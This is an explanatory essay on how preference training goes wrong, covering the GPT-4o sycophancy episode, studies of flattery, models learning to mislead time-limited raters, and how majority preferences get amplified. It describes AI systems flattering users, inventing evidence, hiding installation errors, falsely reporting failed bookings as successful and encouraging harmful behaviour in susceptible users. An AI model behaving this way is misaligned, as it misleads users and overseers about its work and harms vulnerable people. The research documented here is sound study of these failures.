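OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

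OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explained that it trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

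Shapira and colleagues' formula shows how a change of weights could have such an effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreeing answer scores 1 point lower than a correction on the main signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.25, the correction's total reward is 0.5 higher. If that weight alone rises to 0.75, the agreeing answer's total reward is 0.5 higher. With β = 0.5 and 20% agreeing answers at the start, training on the first mixture would reduce agreement to 8%, and training on the second would raise it to 40%.

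A thumbs-up may favour agreement more than an ordinary comparison does, because it comes from the person who asked the question, who has often seen only one answer. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

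Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations gave generally favourable results, but none of those it required for a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The main warning came from some of the expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

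OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some models before release and offer users a choice of personalities. Offering a choice would not necessarily reduce sycophancy, since some users would choose a flattering personality.

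### Whether users prefer flattering models

Several later experiments have compared flattering models with less flattering ones. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

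The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single answer. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

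The sycophantic answers also affected participants' judgement. In the live conversations, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the non-sycophantic one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants described the two models as objective or fair about equally often, which suggests that many did not notice the flattery.

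In the live experiment, however, Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", rather than with a neutral one. Some of the difference in ratings may come from participants disliking condemnation rather than liking flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides and, in some studies, with a third that challenged the user. In one study, 500 people talked to all three, without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they would most like to continue with. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging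 one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate study, people rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support, but no better for practical information.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study, 1,364 people either talked to one of the chatbots every other day for three weeks or had no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot still found it more helpful than users of the neutral one found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory.

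More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree and validate even if that made its answers less accurate. The fourth had no such instructions. In the first test, a user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version answered accurately 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without these instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

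About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss a policy question such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions, so the lower ratings did not reflect worse results.

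These ratings would give a developer reason to avoid the accuracy-first version, but little reason to make a model more sycophantic than the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one test. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants preferred a flattering model even to a neutral one, perhaps because they wanted help with personal troubles rather than with a policy question or an email.

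### Reward hacking or a badly chosen target

Many writers treat sycophancy as reward hacking. Lilian Weng (2024) includes answers that mimic a user's preferences among her main examples of reward hacking in language models. Anthropic, in a post about reward tampering, gives flattery as an example of specification gaming. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* classifies sycophancy as misspecified-reward exploitation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, written after the GPT-4o episode, uses a definition in which sycophantic models exploit quirks in their human evaluators instead of improving their answers.

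These descriptions fit GPT-4o if the true reward is what OpenAI wanted. The company's published standards for its models' behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, but training rewarded it.

Shapira and colleagues instead argue that a reward model that favours agreement has learned what raters favour, and that the fault lies in using raters' preferences as the target. They contrast this with rewards that check an answer directly, for instance by running tests on a program. A reward model trained on preferences can score wrong answers above right ones while working as designed, whereas a direct check that did so would be badly built.

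This disagreement affects which remedy developers should choose. If reward models exaggerate raters' preference for agreement, more comparisons or a larger model should help. If they have learned that preference accurately, more comparisons of the same kind will only reinforce it. Developers would then have to change who judges the responses, what raters know, or what the reward includes. Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports using feedback based on written rules or oversight by other models.

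Whether reward models exaggerate people's preference for agreement and flattery is still unsettled. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, reward models' preferences differed from people's more often on agreement with the user than on lists. Naveed and Fain's results also allow for exaggeration, because a reward model that gave ever higher scores for more flattery would depart from users who see no improvement beyond a certain point. For GPT-4o, the available evidence suggests little gap between what training rewarded and what users preferred, since users in the A/B test seemed to approve of the trained model.

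When a user has a fact wrong, raters would probably judge the responses differently if they knew the truth. Hardly anyone who looked up whether muscle turns into fat would still prefer the answer that says it does, though Sharma and colleagues did not let their crowd workers check the facts and judge again. It is less clear whether better-informed raters would change their preferences about personal advice. In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Yet three weeks of using a sycophantic chatbot did not put Ibrahim and colleagues' participants off it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may change once people can see that a model is flattering them. Researchers could test this by telling users how the chatbot treats other people's accounts of similar disputes, then asking them to rate it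 again.

If raters would change their minds after checking, their informed verdict agrees with the Model Spec, and the error comes from judging too quickly. But some people may know that a chatbot is merely taking their side and still want it to. Their informed verdict conflicts with OpenAI's stated intention, so a model that learned it correctly would have a specification problem. OpenAI was also less firm about this intention in practice than in writing, since it released the update because users approved of it and reversed the decision only after seeing how the model behaved in public.

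## Wrong answers that convince raters

Some raters approve of an answer only because they are mistaken about it, unlike those who knowingly choose flattery. In an early example from OpenAI's research with DeepMind, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that was closer to the goal, and an algorithm fitted a reward to these choices. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Grasping was harder to judge from a video, because a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it.

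OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. The raters' goal and the learning algorithm stayed the same, but the raters could now see when the hand was holding nothing. Raters judging a chatbot's answer usually lack the time to check it.

### Reading and programming against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers from a model before and after preference training. They used two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Three to five people with no time limit had established which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests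 (34 on average).

Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they imitated how raters test programs. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for the problem.

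People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions from each task, without knowing which model had written them. The reading task had 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage, had three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

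| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Incorrect verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Preference training barely changed how often the models were correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

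The judges were no less careful with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the row, made more errors with the trained model, so a few gullible people did not account for the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

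### How the errors escaped notice

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument could start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their flaws were harder to spot. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented statistics about the economic benefits. A judge agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also quoted selectively from the passage, which can mislead even a reader who looks up the quotation.

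After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Judges who could not follow the code had to rely on the three to five tests they wrote themselves. These programs could pass all of those tests, whereas incorrect programs from before training typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

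Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Criticism of the set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the original code and concluded that faults in the training set-up may explain much of the result. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens during training, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. Because the language model usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model had no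 story to check it against, training could reward little except sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but not all of the original result, which may also have depended on the older model or the prompts.

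In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues think the token limit may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read. They did not rerun this task or repeat any of the human judging.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because human raters also work with limited information. The team's first author added that judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that the Wen paper never mentions this choice and that the earlier judges had other help judging whether an argument was correct.

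The reply is partly right about raters. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, so judges with three minutes could read only part of it. But they could still look up a quotation, which a reward model without the story cannot do. There is also no obvious reason for a developer to withhold the text from the model that has to answer questions about it.

The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary preference training produces misleading answers. It is still good evidence about raters, because people with the passage in front of them accepted far more wrong answers from one model than from the other. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training on paid raters' judgements.

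### Raters who see only part of what happened

In theory, the incentive exists even when the reward model is perfect. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider raters who compare two courses of events but see only some of what happened in each. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and o(s) the part that the raters see. The raters form beliefs about what might have produced o(s), and they value s at

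G_obs(s) = average of G(s′) over the events s′ that they think may have happened.

If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these values, a reward model with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs exactly. Training then maximises how good events look to the raters instead of how good the events are.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Raters see only the log. The assistant earns 1 point for the driver and another 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can also suppress error messages, which loses it 1 more point if the installation fails. If the log shows only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of −5.

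Suppose raters consider these two explanations equally likely. They then value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 and a visible failure at −4. Hiding a failure makes the result look 2 points better but actually makes it 1 point worse. The table shows the average value of each policy in this case, assuming CUDA installs successfully half the time, and in a second case where it rarely installs and raters are more suspicious.

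| Policy | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Value to raters | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Value to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try CUDA and show any error, but training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that, compared with the reference policy, a policy looks better to raters and makes them overestimate it more. "Deceptive" refers to the raters' false beliefs and does not require the model to intend anything. Mild suspicion doesn't prevent it, because with these numbers training favors hiding errors until the raters are more than 83% sure that a log showing only the driver conceals a failure.

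Very suspicious raters create the opposite problem. In the second case, the assistant should install the driver and stop, but raters who see such a short log assume that it has hidden something. Training therefore favours an open attempt that will probably fail, because it shows that the assistant has hidden nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: giving up true value so that raters underestimate the policy less. In another of their examples, an assistant proves that an installation worked by printing a long log that the raters would rather not see. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

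Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways such training can go wrong, provided that the same events always look the same to raters. If the policy that raters judge best is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that raters undervalue. The result also applies to DPO because it learns from the same comparisons.

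### Feedback from simulated users

Developers can also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who often can't see what a model did on their behalf. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), with other language models playing the users. They took the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that the simulated users rated highly or poorly.

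In one task, the assistant tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give the assistant low ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another task, users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. If they rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, by giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. It treated susceptible users differently even in a version where their backgrounds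 did not describe them as gullible.

Average results can easily hide such behaviour. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety data to the training improved the model's scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total.

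Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly because an experiment like this could harm real ones, and wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many people would give it. The researchers also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's own messages may reveal which tricks will work on that person.

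In the booking task, the user clearly approves only because they don't yet know that they have no ticket, which they will discover at the airport. The drug conversations are less clear. The user can read the whole answer and may already know that drugs are harmful, so more facts might not change the rating. Some of these users would later regret their rating, which would make the rating short-sighted rather than uninformed.

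### Giving raters more help

OpenAI could help raters in the grasping experiment by adding white lines because it knew what they were missing. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, judges had experience, ten minutes and the ability to run tests, but they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's incorrect programs. Researchers have proposed more elaborate help, such as having models divide a task into smaller steps, write tests, criticise an answer or debate each other in front of the judge. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Wen and colleagues also did not vary the ability of their own judges, so their results can't show how much better an expert would have done. Expertise doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice a problem, since the expert testers of the GPT-4o update did not identify its flattery.

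Chandna and colleagues' rerun suggests that a better-informed scorer can make a large difference. Accuracy reached 72% when both the language model and the reward model scoring it had the whole story, and stayed near chance when they did not. However, the language model regained the story at the same time as the scorer, so the experiment can't show how much the scorer's information contributed. The scorer was also a reward model rather than a person.

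An outside check can also lead a model to replace one harmful behaviour with another. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove training conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully, which reduced harmful behaviour in some tasks. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The checking model was worse at recognising this as harmful, and a human checker might be too.

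### Measuring an informed verdict

One may object that a comparison with a hypothetical verdict proves little. Wen and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with an answer key and a set of tests that other people had produced without time limits. They never asked the same judges to judge again, so they did not directly measure what those judges would have decided with better information. The key could contain mistakes, and a program that passes 34 tests may still be incorrect.

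Even a partial measurement can establish that there is a gap between what raters approve and what is correct. If a rater approves a program and then sees it fail a test, there is no need to know what a perfectly informed rater would think of the rest of it. Developers can estimate the size of the gap by having people thoroughly check a random sample of approved answers. If they check 200 and find 90 to be wrong, the error rate is about 45%, give or take 7 percentage points. This counts only the errors that the checkers can find, so it is a minimum, and a low figure would not prove that the answers are sound.

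Correcting for what raters could not see does not always recover the informed verdict from ordinary comparisons. In a small experiment by Lang and colleagues, with four cases in which ordinary training failed, this correction led to the best policy in three. It failed in the fourth because the comparisons did not contain enough information. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so raters' comparisons can establish only the average value of the two. A reward function that greatly overvalues suppressing errors would fit the raters' choices equally well, even for someone who knew exactly what the raters believed. Someone has to look at the commands to rule it out. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements made with full information with many ordinary ones, which are easier to collect.

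The objection is stronger when there is no answer key. Two well-informed people may disagree about advice on a personal problem, and their conclusions may depend on which facts they consider.

In several of these experiments, comparing the reward model with new verdicts from the raters would reveal little or nothing wrong. Lang and colleagues assume that the reward model matches the raters perfectly, and Williams and colleagues used the simulated users' ratings themselves as the reward. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward had a correlation of 0.59 with judges' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two judges (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and the verdicts (0.49). It is less clear what the comparison would show for their reading task, because the reward model never saw the story and so can't have matched the judges perfectly,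 though the judges' approval did rise.

Comparing the raters' verdicts with those they would give if better informed reveals the fault. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment wanted correct answers and earned more for recognising them, but the trained models had learned what people would approve of in ten minutes or less rather than what they wanted. The raters' informed verdicts would also match the developers' intention, since both favour correct answers. Wen and colleagues call this reward hacking because they take correctness as the true reward. Someone who took the raters' actual verdicts as the true reward would not call it reward hacking.

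## Raters who disagree with one another

Raters who have all the facts and enough time may still want different answers. Preference training combines their choices into a single score for each answer, which settles the disagreement in a way developers usually haven't chosen. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

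They imagine a company that trains a chatbot on its customers' feedback to advise students applying to college. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the advice for most customers but seriously harms the students who need the grant. It can happen even if every customer gives honest, error-free feedback and the reward model predicts their choices perfectly.

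### A ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning settles such disagreements by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over all possible answers. The proof assumes that developers compare every pair of answers equally often, collect unlimited comparisons and use a reward model that can give any answer any score. One answer then scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

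Training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the scores must rank the answers in the order of their actual average win rates.

Suppose 60% of raters rank answer a over b over c, and 40% rank b over c over a. The table shows how often each answer wins and the scores that best fit these choices, with c's score set to zero.

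| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Sum | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

Answer b gets the highest score, although 60% of raters like answer a best. The fitted scores imply that raters prefer b to a 58% of the time, when they actually prefer a 60% of the time. More comparisons would not correct this, because under the Bradley–Terry formula no three scores can reproduce how raters split on all three pairs of answers.

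An answer can win without being any rater's favourite. Suppose that half the raters rank four answers a, b, d, c and the other half rank them c, b, d, a. The win rates of b against the other three answers add up to 2, compared with 1.5 for a and for c. Answer b does well because every rater ranks it second. On a contested question, b might be a cautious answer that neither side dislikes much.

The outcome also depends on which answers raters see. If they had not seen c in the three-answer example, a would have scored higher than b. Developers usually draw pairs from their own model's answers, which do not cover all possible answers evenly, so the Borda count describes real reward models only approximately.

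### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. Half of them may value the second answer 3 points more than the first and the other half 1 point less, which makes the second better by 1 point on average. Or half may value it 1 point more and the other half 3 points less, which makes it worse by 1 point on average. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which answer does more good overall.

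Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks answers by average value if raters' differences behave like random noise that affects every answer equally. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because a few students care far more about the grant than everyone else does. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, since the people with the most extreme views would gain the most influence.

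Raters can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. In the three-answer example, the raters who like a best could falsely claim to prefer c to b. If more than a third of them did so, b's total would fall below a's total of 1.2, and a would win. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

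Raters can disagree simply because they have different instructions. In one part of a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on each part and on both together. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers, each with a safe and a harmful response to a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

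| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the researchers used a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and they scored each answer by the bottom of its range. The range tends to be wide where the two kinds of judgement conflict, as they do for an answer that is helpful but harmful. When the researchers used the average of the range instead, the model gave the harmful answer the higher score 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary reward model did, so the improvement came from using the bottom of the range.

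The researchers had to alter the data to study this effect. Most prompts in the harmlessness part of the original dataset were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so a reward model could tell from the prompt which standard to apply. To remove this clue, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the opposite standard. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a reward model can't tell which standard a rater used, but not how much this affected models trained on the original labels.

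### How optimisation sharpens a split

With a small β, a 60/40 preference between two answers leads the ideal model to give the preferred one almost every time, as with the 73/27 split in the first section. If both answers start out equally likely and β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the same result in terms of p, the share of raters who prefer answer y to the alternative:

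π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β).

They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.01, even a split of 51 to 49 becomes 98 to 2. In the three-answer example, if all three answers start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the model gives b about 95% of the time and a, the favourite of 60% of raters, less than 5% of the time.

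Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a model practically ignores minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even if the reward model represents raters perfectly. A low β is one cause, and the reference model is another. With β = 1, training preserves a 60/40 split only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. The KL penalty can also suppress the majority's choice. If the reference model gives that choice 1% of the time and the other answer 99%, the trained model gives the majority's choice only about 1.5% of the time.

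Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two reference models and found that one answer was often far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each additional word makes an exact text less probable. A model can also express the same view in many wordings, so the probabilities of two particular answers don't show how often it expresses each view.

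### Two ways to keep the spread

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a reward for variety. The model then maximises

average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x).

The average of −log π(y|x) is the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more answers. The best model gives each answer with a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), so if raters split 60/40 between two answers, the model produces them in a ratio of 60 to 40. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching and prove that no other penalty based on an answer's probability achieves it, apart from variants that lead to the same solution.

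But without the KL penalty, nothing stops the model from producing meaningless strings of words that the reward model scores too highly. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters this way, its perplexity was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text's words are on average, and is usually low for natural text.) They therefore applied the new term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

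They measured how far the trained model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers diverged from those implied by the reward model, with zero meaning a perfect match. At the best of three settings of β, the revised method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model. The smaller model's best setting first multiplied the reward model's scores by ten, which sharpened the split that the model was trained to match. In the larger model's best run, average answer length grew from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so answers became less varied by the paper's own measure, even though the method was meant to encourage variety.

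Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate two effects of the KL penalty, which can be written as

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π, π_ref) − β · H(π).

H(π) is the entropy. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is high when the model gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. Ordinary training gives both terms the same coefficient. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own coefficient, α, and the ideal model becomes

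π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α).

If α = β, this is ordinary preference training. If α = 1, the model reproduces raters' shares except that the reference model still pulls on the result, and a small β weakens that pull. In the example where the majority's choice started at 1%, keeping α at 1 and lowering β from 1 to 0.1 would raise its final share from 1.5% to 49%. The method also works without a separate reward model, by giving the two log-probability terms in the DPO loss different coefficients.

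Slocum and colleagues tested their method on models with 7 billion parameters. On all nine combinations of measures they tried, it gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO at a higher temperature (which makes each word choice more random). Variety also helped with hard problems. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another, a model that always tries the first will keep failing on problems that need the second. When models had 128 attempts at each hard problem in a set of school mathematics questions, the new method outperformed ordinary DPO by 10%. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

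The best results came from values of α between β and 1, because answers got worse when α was too high. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one dataset, and other researchers think much of this disagreement is random error. If so, favouring the majority filters out mistakes.

### Should a model match the spread of opinion?

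Slocum and colleagues illustrate the case for matching with an imaginary survey on how best to reduce income inequality. Raising the minimum wage gets 55% of the votes, and three other policies share the rest. A model that recommends a higher minimum wage 99% of the time would hide the other views from the people who rely on it. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

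However, a single user usually sees one answer rather than a thousand samples. Suppose that users split 60/40 like the raters and the model can't tell which group a user belongs to. If it always gives the majority's answer, 60% of users get the one they prefer. If it matches the split by giving the majority's answer 60% of the time, only 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Matching raises a minority user's chance of getting the preferred answer from 0% to 40%, but lowers a majority user's chance from 100% to 60%. The restaurant chain would also gain little from a randomly chosen recommendation, and one answer that reports how customers are divided would be more useful to it.

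Matching the split among raters is not a sensible goal for questions with a correct answer. If 30% of raters believe a falsehood, the model shouldn't repeat it 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for matching only where an answer depends on opinion or preference. People can disagree about which questions those are.

A model that matches the reward model can also fail to match the raters. With the fitted scores from the three-answer example, perfect preference matching would produce answer a 38% of the time, answer b 51% and answer c 11%. But 60% of raters like a best, 40% like b best, and every rater prefers b to c. Xiao and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the reward model describes raters correctly, which a single set of scores can't do here.

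How developers should treat a 60/40 split between two answers also depends on what produced it. Every rater may be unsure and choose the first answer 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may firmly prefer the first answer and 40% the second. Giving the majority's answer overrides nobody's settled view in the first case, but overrides 40% of raters in the second. Pooled comparisons look the same either way. Developers could tell the cases apart by showing the same raters the same pairs again and recording each rater's choices.

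### Choosing a voting rule

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer et al. (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that the field can help developers decide how to turn conflicting feedback into consistent data about collective preferences, or how to use that feedback directly to make collective choices about a model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of preference training contains a rule for making collective decisions, so it is "not value-neutral". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes alignment as partly the problem of finding fair principles for combining people's different values.

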